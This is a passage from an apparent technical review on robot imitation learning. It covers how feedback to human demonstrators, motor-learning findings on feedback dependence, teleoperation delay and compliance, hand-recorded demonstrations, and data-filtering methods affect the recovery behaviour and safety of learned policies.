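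This expert violated one of the theorem's assumptions, because its actions depended on hidden plans and counters as well as on the current state. People violate it too, for example when they pause to think. The policy also had to predict sequences of commands, and the later commands in each training sequence belonged to states the robot had reached through noise. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the theorem, but it does give a reason to be careful about applying the theorem to human demonstrators.

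Zeng and colleagues also question how much compounding error matters once data are plentiful. They studied how many commands a policy should execute before taking a new observation. With 100 demonstrations, compounding error strongly influenced the best number. With more than 200, the expert's hidden plans mattered much more. DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions, but policies that had copied the expert's pauses and repeated alignments still got stuck in loops, a problem that more examples of recovery would not solve.

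### How many near misses could feedback remove?

Suppose a gripper moves down the middle of a corridor, and its sideways deviation follows a normal distribution centered on zero. Any deviation of more than 3 cm to either side counts as a near miss. Without feedback, the demonstrator's deviation has a standard deviation of 2 cm, so about 1,336 of every 10,000 recorded frames are near misses. If feedback halves the standard deviation to 1 cm, the number falls to 27, a 98% reduction in near-miss data.

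If the policy still deviates with a standard deviation of 2 cm, it will spend 1,336 of every 10,000 steps in near-miss states, but only 27 of every 10,000 recorded frames show those states. Coverage is worse at more than 4 cm off course, where the policy spends 455 of every 10,000 steps and the recordings contain fewer than one frame in 10,000. To match the original 1,336 near-miss frames, the demonstrator would have to record about 495,000 frames.

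However, cleaner data may also make the policy steadier, so that it needs those frames less often. Suppose the policy trained without feedback fails to recover from 10% of its near-miss steps, or about 134 failures per 10,000 steps. The table gives the failure rate per near-miss step at which the policy trained with feedback would have as many failures overall.

| Policy's standard deviation after feedback | Near-miss steps per 10,000 | Failure rate that would give 134 failures |
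|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1,336 | 10% |
| 1.5 cm | 455 | 29% |
| 1 cm | 27 | None; even 100% would give only 27 |

If feedback to the demonstrator doesn't reduce the policy's deviation, any loss of skill at recovery makes the policy less safe. If the policy's deviation is 1.5 cm, its chance of failing in a near-miss state can nearly triple before feedback makes it less safe overall. If its deviation falls as far as the demonstrator's did, feedback makes the policy safer even if it never recovers from a near-miss state.

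Real deviations may not follow a normal curve, and successive frames are not independent. The table sets the policy's steadiness and its skill at recovery separately, but nobody can do that in practice because both come from the same data. The figure of 1,336 frames also overstates what the demonstrator taught about recovery, because some of those frames show the gripper still drifting outward. Behavior cloning copies that drift, and it also copies corrections that achieve nothing.

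### Collecting recoveries on purpose

Two robot experiments went further than leaving natural errors in the data and set out to produce recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, first trained a policy on ordinary demonstrations. A person then watched it run, holding a virtual-reality controller, and pressed a button to take over when failure looked imminent. Two rules governed what happened next:

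1. The operator first brought the robot back to a familiar earlier state, which Hu and colleagues call recovery, and then completed the current sub-task, which they call correction.
2. The episode ended there, even if the task had further stages.

The dataset kept the operator's part of these episodes, along with complete runs in which the policy succeeded alone. The first rule relies on the idea that going back is easier to learn than going forward. For example, a shirt can lie on a table in many acceptable positions, but the hanger has to enter the collar in almost exactly one way. The second rule keeps the operator from spending time on later stages that the policy would have reached in a different state.

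The robot had two arms and hung shirts, sealed containers and packed takeout boxes. After six rounds and 5 hours of data, it hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Earlier projects had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and roughly 64% with 116 hours, but with different robots and policies. For a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues collected a matched amount of data on the same robot using full demonstrations of shirt hanging, and found RaC at least twice as data-efficient. They lacked the resources to run that control for the other two real tasks. RaC also did better than human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which a person takes over in the same way but is not told to go back first.

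The comparison with HG-DAgger is more informative here because both methods collect data where the policy goes wrong. In simulation, operators who followed the first rule recorded one to two frames of correction for each frame of recovery. Without the rule, the ratio of correction to recovery grew from 3:1 to 10:1. Ordinary datasets contain even fewer recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, 3.68% of episodes included a recovery.

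Hu and colleagues measured success rates, which retrying can raise without making the robot safer. If one attempt works half the time, at least one of three attempts works 87.5% of the time. But if each attempt carries a 2% chance of hitting something, three attempts carry almost a 6% chance. The results don't include collisions or contact forces, and the robot's motion software avoided some collisions whatever the policy commanded. In one simulated run, a policy trained on full demonstrations kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success. Backing off and trying again would have been gentler, which suggests that retrying may have a safety benefit.

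In Huang, Liao and colleagues' *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), a second person interfered while the demonstrator operated a robot to pick up a piece of fruit and put it on a plate. When the gripper came within 15 cm of the fruit, the second person moved or turned it. They could also move the plate, or change the instruction after the grasp so that the fruit had to go somewhere else. The demonstrator had to adapt, and sometimes missed and tried again.

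Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model separately on 80 of these disturbed episodes (96,000 frames) and on 120 ordinary episodes (90,000 frames). At the standard table height, with nobody interfering, success averaged 100% with the disturbed data and 47% with the ordinary data. When someone moved the fruit or the plate during the test, the rates were 88% and 0%. Across a mix of tests, training on a fifth of the disturbed data gave 65% success, compared with 24% for the full ordinary set. The robot also sometimes reached again after closing its gripper on nothing.

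Recovery can't explain all of this result. The disturbed episodes varied the height of the table and placed fruit all over it, while the ordinary ones used one height and kept the fruit near the center. The policy trained on ordinary data scored zero whenever the fruit started elsewhere, even if nobody touched it. A control group with varied starting positions and no interference would have separated the effect of recovery from the effect of varied setups, but Huang and colleagues didn't include one. They also ran only ten trials per task. The method needed about the same recording time per frame as ordinary demonstration, but that time doesn't include the labor of the second person it requires.

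A smaller policy on another robot became more robust with disturbed data but moved back and forth as it tried to grasp objects at different heights. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too small for data with many states and inconsistent actions. This may help reconcile their results with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that variation hurt. Demonstrations that cover more states teach a policy what to do in more situations, but if demonstrators act differently in similar states, the policy has no single action to learn.

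Neither experiment shows that a policy became safer. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, counts robustness as evidence of safety only if a study ties it to reduced hazards or to keeping failures from spreading. A robot that can find an orange after it has been moved is more robust, but it might still knock over a glass on the way.

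### Which kinds of feedback could do harm

Hu et al. and Huang et al. both added recoveries and saw success rise, which makes it plausible that removing recoveries would do harm. But neither study varied the feedback that demonstrators received, and no experiment has yet shown that a warning removed enough recoveries to make a policy less safe.

The risk also depends on what triggers the warning. A speed warning mainly removes movements that the robot could not reproduce, which would have been poor examples of recovery anyway. ARCap's collision warning starts only at contact, so demonstrators can still come close to a collision and steer away. An alert that sounds a few centimeters before contact is more likely to remove near misses from the data, especially if demonstrators learn to stay well outside the distance that triggers it.

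Switching off such an alert would be a crude remedy. Hu and colleagues argue that a policy's mistakes depend on the policy, so even failures that people stage may not resemble the ones it will make. A demonstrator's accidental slips match those mistakes no better. Developers could leave the alert on for ordinary demonstrations and collect recoveries separately, by adding noise or by taking over from the trained policy.

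Feedback could help with that second stage as well. RaC's operators saw a heatmap over the camera image that marked where the grippers had spent time in the original demonstrations, so they knew where to return the robot. Unlike a warning, this instrumented feedback helps a person recover after something has already gone wrong. Hu and colleagues did not test RaC without the heatmap, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

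## The view that feedback should be judged by what remains after it is withdrawn

Motor learning researchers would test all of these systems by switching the feedback off, waiting a few days and seeing what the demonstrator can still do. Few robot experiments include this test. Motor learning experiments give some reason to think that feedback can improve a person's performance in practice but leave them worse at the skill afterwards.

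### Performance and learning

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, use "learning" to mean a relatively permanent gain in what a person is capable of. A trainer watching practice sees performance, which also depends on temporary influences, such as encouragement and feedback that raise it or tiredness and boredom that lower it. If a demonstrator keeps a ghost arm green for an hour, the trainer knows only that they can do the task while the ghost arm is visible.

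A retention test isolates learning only if enough time passes for the temporary effects to wear off. Everyone must also take the test under the same conditions, whatever feedback they had in practice, or the test will again measure the effect of the feedback. Schmidt and Bjork treat performance on a slightly different task or in a different setting as another measure of learning.

Trainers often don't see their trainees after feedback is withdrawn, and trainees' preferences can be misleading. In a study of keyboard training that Schmidt and Bjork cite, people learned least from the practice schedules they liked best. A robotics company could make the same mistake by choosing the feedback device that novices prefer or that yields the most usable recordings in the first week.

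The US Army, which funded some of the early experiments, has a version of this problem. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) explains that soldiers can learn in training exactly where each shot landed, but on a battlefield, dust, smoke or poor light may keep them from seeing whether they hit anything.

### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed the experiments on feedback and motor learning. Almost all of them had measured performance only while people were receiving feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro recount the surprising finding, from the few experiments with a follow-up test, that people who had received less feedback, or had received it later, did worse during practice but better a few days afterwards without feedback.

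The guidance hypothesis, which developed from that review, is an attempt to explain this. Feedback guides people toward the correct movement, so they improve quickly, but they may come to need the guidance. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that feedback is good for learning when people use it to reduce error and bad when they rely on it. Researchers have suggested several ways reliance could do harm.

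The feedback signal can become part of the task. *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types* (Chiou and Chang, 2016) describes an experiment in which people had to swing both arms at the same speed with one arm a quarter of a cycle ahead, which is hard to do by feel. A screen showed a dot that the right arm moved sideways and the left arm moved up and down, so that correct movement drew a circle. People managed it within five minutes, but their performance collapsed when the dot disappeared. *Transposing musical skill* (Dyer, Stapleton and Rodger, 2016) argues that such learners learn to steer the dot without ever learning the arm movement. A demonstrator who watches a ghost arm instead of the real gripper and table may likewise learn only how to steer the ghost arm.

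People may also neglect their own senses. Normally they can feel and see roughly how a movement went, and with practice they get better at judging whether it was right. If a number or a buzz gives them the answer every time, they have little reason to practice judging, so they can't detect their errors when the feedback is gone.

Finally, frequent feedback can lead people to correct errors that need no correction. Suppose someone aims at exactly the right duration for a movement, but their attempts vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 20 ms. When they see that one attempt was 20 ms too long, they shorten the next by 20 ms. If they cancel every error in full, each new error equals the new random deviation minus the previous one, and the standard deviation rises to 20 × √2, or about 28 ms. If they see 15 errors together and correct for the average, it rises only to 20 × √(1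 + 1/15), or about 21 ms. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that this extra variability may prevent a learner from forming a stable plan for the movement. It could also affect robot data directly, since the policies in Sun and colleagues' simulation learned much less from demonstrations that varied.

### Schedules that withhold feedback

If reliance is the problem, trainers should leave gaps in the feedback and give learners time to judge for themselves. Researchers have tried this in several ways.

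The simplest is to give feedback on fewer trials. Experiments in 1978 and 1981 seemed to show that people learned more from feedback on 10% of trials than from feedback on every trial, but the 10% group also practiced more. Everyone received feedback ten times, so that group had 100 trials and the other had only ten. Schmidt and Shapiro gave both groups equal practice. Two groups of 16 university students made 102 attempts each to push a slide along a track in exactly 550 ms, reversing direction twice on the way. One group learned its time after every attempt and the other after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the second group had slightly smaller errors, but the difference was far from significant.

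Winstein's doctoral experiments, which Schmidt and Shapiro describe, used a harder task. People moved a lever back and forth through three reversals, each at a set time, and a screen then drew their movement over the correct one. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) compared feedback on every trial with a faded schedule, which gave feedback on half the trials, often at first and then gradually less. Schmidt and Bjork report that the two groups did about equally well in practice. In later tests the faded group did better, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes. It did better even when both groups received feedback during the test.

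The faded group received less feedback and got most of it at the start, so this comparison can't show whether the amount or the timing helped. Results within the same paper also differed. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, reports that Winstein and Schmidt's first experiment found no harm from feedback on every trial.

Trainers can also delay feedback and give it for several trials at once. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) credit this method to an experiment Lavery published in 1962, which used summaries of 20 trials. In Schmidt and Shapiro's version, 72 students practiced the slide task with a target of 1,000 ms. The experimenter plotted each attempt on a graph and showed the student the graph after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 attempts, so every student eventually saw all of their errors.

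| Attempts in each summary | Average bias in practice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 ms |
| 5 | 31.8 ms |
| 10 | 48.4 ms |
| 15 | 52.1 ms |

Bias here means how far a student's average time was from the target, in either direction. Ten minutes after practice, the groups did not differ reliably. Two days later the order had reversed. Bias was 50.6 ms for students who had seen every result at once and 25.6 ms for those who had waited for 15. (One sentence in the report attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, but the rest of its analysis makes clear which is which.)

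How much the students' attempts varied around their own average hardly differed between groups at any stage. During practice, the standard deviation was 30.8 ms with feedback after every attempt and 26.0 ms with summaries of 15 attempts. The overcorrection argument predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap was smaller than in the calculation above and wasn't statistically significant. The large difference two days later was in bias. Schmidt and Shapiro think that students who had relied on frequent feedback drifted away from the target without noticing. The experiment therefore fits poor error detection better than an unstable movement plan.

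This kind of drift could be harder for someone recording demonstrations to spot than clumsiness. Each recording in a session would resemble the one before, even if, for example, the approach gradually became faster or the grip harder.

Delaying feedback by even a few seconds may give people time to judge their own movement. Schmidt and Shapiro tested this with 78 students in three equal groups. The first group watched a timer that stopped at the end of each movement, so they saw their time immediately. For the other two groups, the experimenter covered the timer for eight seconds, and one of these groups had to guess their error before seeing it. During practice, all three groups reached about the same level. Two days later, without feedback, the standard deviation of the students' times was 167 ms in the instant group, 142 ms in the group that simply waited and 103 ms in the group that guessed.

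A repeat with 60 students again found the largest errors in the instant group, but this time the difference was not significant. Making students guess helped in two of Schmidt and Shapiro's experiments and did not help in two others. Schmidt and Shapiro suspect that guessing matters but that people do it anyway if they have time. When asked, most students in a group that had not been told to guess said they had guessed.

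Concurrent feedback leaves no such pause. Dyer and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Vander Linden, Cauraugh and Greene, on producing a set amount of force, as early evidence of dependence. The recent grip-force experiment by Akizuki and colleagues compared feedback during the squeeze with feedback after it. One group of 14 watched a live trace of their grip force and tried to keep it on a target line. Another group of 14 squeezed in front of a blank screen, relying on their own sense of the force, and then studied their trace and the target line for 30 seconds.

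The trainer can also stay silent unless the error exceeds some tolerance. Marschall and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen in which people practiced 100 golf putts. One group received feedback on every putt, and another only when the distance was off by more than 10%. For a third group the tolerance shrank from 20% to 5%, and for a fourth it grew from zero to 20%. The group that received constant feedback putted best during practice, but the group with the fixed 10% tolerance putted best later.

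With a band, learners can also take silence to mean that the movement was good enough, which may stop them from trying to correct small random errors. In the earlier example, a band of 40 ms on either side would result in no feedback on about 95% of a well-aimed learner's attempts.

*Decreasing the Proportion of Self-Control Trials* (Patterson and colleagues, 2011) notes that learners who choose when to receive feedback tend to ask for it often at first and less later, which amounts to fading. Choosing also seems to have some value of its own. *Self-Controlled KR Schedules* (Patterson and colleagues, 2013) found that people who controlled their feedback did better on a transfer test than partners who did not. In experiments of this kind, the partner receives feedback on the trials that the other person chose, so both get the same amount.

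None of these schedules works in every case. Marschall and colleagues found only a weak overall benefit when they pooled 40 studies. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (1998), Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. Demonstrating a task to a robot may be more like skiing than like pushing a slide along a track.

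### Predictions for demonstrators

The experiments above measured people and none of them trained a robot, so everything in this part is a prediction. The claims about what demonstrators will notice follow fairly directly from the guidance hypothesis. The claims about near-miss states also depend on the assumption that a demonstrator's habits carry over into the recordings.

Consider again the demonstrator who carries a peg past an obstacle, and suppose that a sensor measures the distance between the two.

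*Recording with feedback on.* During both practice and recording, the handle vibrates in proportion to how close the peg is to the obstacle. The demonstrator will probably make only small errors, keep a steady distance, and correct any drift quickly because they feel the vibration change at once. But they will begin many of these corrections at the first change, while the peg is still well clear, so the recordings will contain few states very close to the obstacle and few examples of recovering from them. The demonstrator will also get little practice in judging the distance by eye, though this won't be noticeable while the sensor works.

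*Recording after faded training, with feedback off.* The demonstrator practices with the vibration, receives it on fewer and fewer runs, and then records without it. Their path should vary more than with the vibration on, and the peg should enter near-miss states more often. They should notice most of these errors themselves and steer away. The recordings would then contain recoveries that start from a range of distances and respond to what the demonstrator sees.

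Switching the vibration off abruptly after constant use should give a worse result. The demonstrator would again enter near-miss states, but would often notice too late or not at all. The recordings could contain as many near misses as after faded training, but with poorer corrections or actual collisions, so counting near-miss states would not distinguish the two cases.

When demonstrations are recorded with feedback only near a limit, the handle vibrates only once the peg is within 10 mm of the obstacle. For most of each run the demonstrator has to judge the movement alone, as the golfers did with their 10% band. The demonstrator's ability to detect errors should therefore suffer less than with continuous vibration, and the warning should prompt a correction when the demonstrator has missed an error. The recordings should include some near-miss states, most of them just inside the 10 mm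 line.

This last prediction is the least certain. The golfers learned about an error after the ball had stopped, whereas the handle vibrates while there is still time to correct. Demonstrators might move toward the obstacle until they feel the vibration and then back off. They would then be relying on the warning just as the guidance hypothesis describes, even if the handle vibrated only 5% of the time. A trainer could check when corrections begin. If nearly all start within a fraction of a second after the vibration, the demonstrator is probably waiting for it.

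| Recording condition | Detecting own errors | Recovery in the recordings | Near-miss states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on throughout | Weak, but hidden while the sensor works | Prompt, and mostly from a safe distance | Few |
| Off after faded training | Strongest of the three | Self-initiated, from varied distances | Most of the three |
| On only near a limit | Fairly strong, unless the demonstrator waits for the warning | Prompted by the warning | Some, mostly just inside the limit |

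If these predictions hold, the best condition depends on what the dataset lacks. A policy that copies poorly because the demonstrations vary too much would benefit from continuous feedback. If a policy fails whenever it drifts, demonstrations that well-trained people record without feedback should be more useful. Faded training also costs more, because the company pays for practice runs that it won't keep.

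Trainers might combine fading with a limit by starting with a warning at 30 mm and reducing the distance to 10 mm over several sessions, so that the demonstrator takes over more of the judging. This resembles Goodwin and Meeuwsen's widening band, in which people also received less feedback as they improved. The widening band did not work better than the fixed band, though, and a proximity warning has to leave enough time to react.

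Robot experiments offer only a little evidence so far. Participants in Bilal and colleagues' study taught a second task without the overlay, but the study had no group that never received feedback, so it can't show whether the overlay had made anyone dependent. Sakr and colleagues' participants kept choosing good starting points after the guidance ended, which suggests that people can learn a strategy from a display and keep using it once the display is gone. But the guidance hypothesis concerns sensing errors during a demonstration, which is a different skill from choosing where to start one.

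### If the feedback never goes off

Developers have a strong reply, which is that most of their systems keep the feedback on during every recording, so a demonstrator may never have to work without it. People who depend on glasses can drive well while wearing them. If the vibration produces better recordings, it may not matter what the demonstrator could do without it later.

A rival theory from motor learning research supports the developers. Under the specificity-of-learning hypothesis, described by Chiou and Chang, people build a skill around the sensory information they have in practice and perform best when they have the same information later. If so, a demonstrator who will record with an overlay should train with one. But the hypothesis also suggests that dependence on feedback can grow with experience. In an aiming experiment by Proteau and colleagues, the more people had practiced,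 the more their performance suffered when the feedback was removed. Full-time operators who record for weeks with constant feedback might therefore be more dependent on it than the novices in most studies.

That would matter when demonstrators' equipment changes. A person who learned on a vibrating handle may move to a site with plain teleoperation, the company may adopt a cheaper device, or a sensor may fail during a shift. The guidance hypothesis predicts that recordings would then get worse, and that they would worsen more for people trained with constant feedback than for people whose feedback was faded during training. A company that uses one device everywhere and stops recording when a sensor fails has less reason to worry.

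Anyone who judges feedback by what remains after it is withdrawn would still have to consider what the feedback doesn't measure. Takahashi and colleagues' feasibility score doesn't account for the obstacle, and Yin and colleagues' ghost arm can stay green while it hits a cup. A demonstrator might take a still handle or a green arm as a sign that the movement is safe, notice the cup late and jerk away from it. The software would record the jerk as feasible, and the policy would learn it.

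The founding experiments support this last argument only indirectly. They tested people on the same kind of error that the feedback had reported, such as a movement that took too long, but not on whether they had become worse at noticing other errors. Dyer and colleagues' account of the dot on the screen makes the argument plausible, because a display that takes up all of someone's attention leaves none for the rest of the scene. But feedback might equally free attention, since a demonstrator who doesn't have to think about joint limits can watch the cup.

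The most direct reply comes from Winstein and Schmidt's test with feedback on, where the faded group did better even though the conditions exactly matched the other group's practice. Bjork looks back on the 1992 paper in *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease and Undeterred by the Sense of Difficulty* and lists the belief that training must closely match the later setting among the assumptions that mislead trainers. In another of Schmidt and Bjork's examples, eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target three feet away, and those who had practiced at two and four feet were more accurate than those who had practiced at three.

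So faded training might improve recordings even if the feedback always stays on. However, Winstein and Schmidt gave feedback after each movement, when people could use it only to plan the next attempt. A live overlay changes the movement being recorded, and this immediate help could easily improve the recording more than a modest gain in skill would. The developers' reply is therefore hard to answer for live overlays without new experiments.

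A company could easily check how much its own demonstrators depend on feedback by turning it off for the first few recordings of each shift. Bieńkiewicz, Bringoux and colleagues used a similar test with novice golfers in *The Limitations of Being a Copycat* (2019). The golfers had eight practice sessions, and two of the three groups followed a light or sound display that conveyed an expert's timing. Every session began with five putts at each distance without the display, and performance dropped when it was missing. Testing at the start of a shift is better than at the end because temporary effects have the night to fade. In Schmidt and Shapiro's summary experiment, a test after ten minutes showed no reliable difference between the groups.

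## The view that the equipment or the data should be fixed instead of the demonstrator

Coaching helps only if the demonstrator can correct a poor motion, and often they can't. If the video from the robot arrives late, even a well-coached operator will overshoot or slow down, and feedback such as a vibrating handle won't reduce the delay. Some engineers would therefore repair the equipment that causes poor motions, or deal with those motions in software after recording, instead of coaching the demonstrator.

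### How delay produces overshoot

Suppose an operator moves a gripper toward a target at 10 cm/s and sees it on a screen with a 200 ms delay. When the gripper appears to reach the target, it is already 2 cm past it. The operator reverses, sees the return late too, and overshoots again unless they have slowed down.

A simple model shows how much operators have to slow down when there is a delay. The operator moves the gripper at a speed of k times the error they see, so with k = 2 per second, a 10 cm error gives a speed of 20 cm/s. If D is the total delay between an error and the response to it, the gripper overshoots when kD is more than 1/e, or about 0.37. When kD is more than π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. An operator with twice the delay therefore has to halve k to avoid overshooting, and the movement takes twice as long.

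The Maniformer team at the robot maker AgiBot measured this slowdown in the simulated test mentioned earlier, in which 200 ms of added delay doubled the time to reach a 2 cm target. Operators moved a gripper to random positions and orientations, with ten trials for each combination of target size and delay. With 800 ms added, the mean time for the 2 cm target was 62 seconds.

These times fit the model well. D includes the simulator's own delay of 33 ms and the operator's reaction time, which *ExtremControl* (2026) puts at roughly 200 ms. Adding 200 ms should then multiply the time by 1.9, and adding 800 ms should multiply it by 4.4. The measured factors were about 2.0 and 4.8. But the team found that cutting delay below about 100 ms brought diminishing returns, where the model predicts a steady gain.

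A delay of 200 ms is common. From released videos, *ExtremControl* estimates delays of between 178 ms and more than 700 ms for ten earlier systems for controlling humanoid robots. Part of the delay arises because the motor controllers receive a target position but no target speed, so the joints always lag behind. Supplying a scaled target speed removed about 70 ms, and the whole system reached a delay of 54 ms. The Maniformer team found that the filters used to smooth an operator's movements also add delay. Some take less than 0.01 ms to compute but delay the motion by more than 200 ms at certain frequencies. An engineer can find and change such a filter, whose effect the operator notices only as a sluggish robot.

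Operators also lose time when one hand controller has to drive several parts of the robot in turn. In one task, operators picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. Their median time fell from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist automatically and the operator's headset steered the base and head.

### Arms that give way

A door handle moves along an arc, and an operator's hand rarely follows that arc exactly. A stiff controller keeps pushing toward the commanded position even when the door can't move there. If the arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 N per meter, a 2 cm error produces 100 N of force. A more compliant controller, with a stiffness of 1,500 N per meter, produces 30 N for the same error.

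The Maniformer team had an experienced operator perform four tasks 30 times with each kind of controller:

| Task | Success, stiff | Success, compliant | Peak force, stiff | Peak force, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 11.2 N | 12.1 N |
| Opening a door | 83.3% | 100% | 120.5 N | 34.6 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80.0% | 100% | 94.4 N | 29.2 N |
| Carrying a box, left / right hand | 86.7% | 100% | 72.6 / 85.3 N | 32.7 / 25.7 N |

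On the three tasks with sustained contact, the operator failed 15 of 90 attempts with the stiff controller and none with the compliant one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Peak force was 55% to 71% lower with the compliant controller, although these figures come from representative runs rather than averages over all 30. The team estimates that 18.5% of its 207,030 recorded hours involve tasks that clearly need compliance.

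Cuan and colleagues' vibrating controller required operators to notice the vibration and back off, whereas a compliant arm limits the force even if nobody notices. If the robot uses the same compliant control when the policy runs, a 2 cm mistake by the policy will produce less force too. But compliance can hide errors in the data. The operator may command positions 2 cm inside the door without any sign of trouble, and a policy that copies those commands on a stiffer robot would press hard.

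These experiments on delay, parallel control and compliance measured operators, and none trained a policy. But the same team found that policies copy most of the detours in their demonstrations, so better equipment plausibly leads to better policies. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its operators could trigger a ready-made motion by button or voice where the interface made manual control awkward, and the policy also learned when to trigger that motion. Demonstrations collected this way produced better policies. On three real tasks, every policy that could trigger the motions did at least as well as its counterpart that couldn't.

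The best interface depends on the task. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach three tasks by moving the robot's arm directly, using a joystick or making hand gestures. Moving the arm directly worked best when orientation or contact mattered, and the joystick worked best for picking up a peg. A company that coaches people to use a joystick better may be training them on the wrong interface for the task.

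### Demonstrations by hand

Demonstrators could also avoid operating a robot at all. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), Akash, Nag and colleagues let people do the task with their own hands while a phone on a headband recorded color and depth. Software then worked out the robot's part:

1. It reconstructed the hand in three dimensions and identified the type of grasp and the moments when the hand closed and opened.
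2. It converted each grasp into a position and angle for a two-fingered gripper.
3. It checked whether the robot could reach the resulting poses. It filled in isolated failures from neighboring poses and discarded any demonstration in which more than 20% of the frames it had kept were out of reach.
4. It rendered what the robot's cameras would have seen, using scans of the room and the objects.

Akash and colleagues had three adults aged 28 to 85 demonstrate putting a wooden cube in a bowl. None of them had used the controllers before. They used a SpaceMouse (a knob that moves in six directions), then a Meta Quest 3 virtual-reality headset, then their own hands. Each person practiced for 15 minutes and recorded 20 demonstrations per interface. The researchers trained a separate policy on each of the nine datasets and ran each policy 30 times on a real robot.

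| Interface | Mean success | Successful runs out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Own hands | 86.7% | 78 |
| SpaceMouse | 45.6% | 41 |
| Meta Quest 3 | 12.2% | 11 |

Hand demonstrations gave the best policy for all three people, but the 90 runs per interface cover only those people and one easy task. Everyone used their hands last, after practicing the task twice, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this favors their method. They also added 80 copies of the hand demonstrations with different lighting and camera positions, and they describe doing this only for the hand datasets. If the other datasets had no such copies, that could explain some of the gap.

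The result is still striking, given that Nechyporenko and colleagues found that only 3 of 225 free hand recordings worked when a robot replayed them. The two success rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and robots differed. But Hand2Robot's software changes much more of the motion, which may reduce the need to warn the demonstrator.

Those changes could themselves cause collisions. The software replaces the hand's approach to the object with a straight line from the robot's starting position. If the demonstrator had reached around a glass, the straight line could pass through it. The cube task wouldn't have revealed this problem, and the results include the number of completed tasks but not the number of collisions.

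### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Engineers can also accept that people will record some poor demonstrations and sort them out later. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy. They first train a policy on everything and run it, 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation, giving each run a result R of +1 for success and −1 for failure. They then use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. Apart from a scaling factor, a demonstration's score is

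the average over all runs of R × (how strongly the demonstration pushed the policy toward its actions in that run).

For example, a demonstration that contributed 1 to a successful run, and 3 and 2 to two failed runs, scores (1 − 3 − 2)/3, or about −1.3. Agia and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train again.

In one test, a robot had to get a bin under a shelf. Demonstrators slid the bin in 80 demonstrations, and in 40 they picked it up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, while policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Two scoring methods that reward consistent demonstrations did poorly because they scored the sliding demonstrations higher.

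A coach could easily make the same mistake. Sliding was smoother and took a single step, so a system that scored smoothness would have encouraged it. CUPID identified the problem only because the policy had already failed with the altered bin, and nobody had that information when the demonstrators were recording. In simulation, too, people's ratings of demonstration quality did not reliably predict which data made the best policy.

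In another test, more relevant to safety, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, and its policy often pulled the book out from under another one, which then fell. Selecting demonstrations with CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%. CUPID could target safety directly if R were −1 only for collisions instead of for every failure, but someone would first have to let the policy collide often enough to score the data.

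### Filtering out moments without progress

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of demonstrations, so it can drop a failed grasp and keep the successful one that follows. It trains a network to estimate how much time separates two images in a typical demonstration. If two seconds have passed but the images show only half a second of normal progress, the segment scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The score for each moment combines the scores around it with the average for the whole demonstration, and *SCIZOR* deletes moments that score above 0.58. A second filter removes segments whose images and actions both closely match those of another segment.

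| Dataset | Share deleted | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, simulated tasks recorded by people of varying skill | 29.6% | 5.4 points |
| Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection | 15.8% | 8.1 points |
| Sirius-Fleet, real robot runs with human corrections | 7.9% | 32.9 points |

Deleting the same amount of data at random did 16.1% worse on average. The progress filter mostly removed slow motion, fumbled grasps and pauses.

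Results depend heavily on the choice of filter and threshold. In *WARP-RM*, Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) trained robots to fold T-shirts, then trained them again with slower demonstrations included in the data. With SCIZOR, success fell from 19 of 20 trials to 2 of 20. With their own filter, which also measures progress, the robots succeeded in all 20 trials both times. But on the slower data, their filter kept only 33.7% of the training segments, while SCIZOR kept 66.7%. When both filters kept the same share in a simulated bottle-sorting task, the difference was small (290 bottles an hour against 270).

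Filters that reward progress could also remove caution. A demonstrator who slows down beside an obstacle briefly makes little progress, and one who backs away makes none. The network learns that slowing down there is normal if everyone does it, but if only the most careful people do, their caution looks like a fault. Yu and colleagues found that their scores fell during mistakes in 23 of 24 cases, but they say this does not establish that the filter keeps useful recoveries.

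Deleting some recoveries doesn't necessarily hurt success. In a knot-tying test by Agia and colleagues, the lower-quality demonstrations included retries and recoveries. CUPID removed many of those demonstrations, and success rose by 38% on average across two ways of selecting data. These demonstrations also progressed at an uneven pace, so removing that inconsistency may have helped more than losing the recoveries hurt. Agia and colleagues measured whether the robot tied the knot but didn't measure how well it recovered from a slip.

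### A filter cannot add a recovery

A filter gives each recorded moment a weight, and a weight of zero deletes the moment. If nobody recorded a recovery from a certain state, no weighting will create one.

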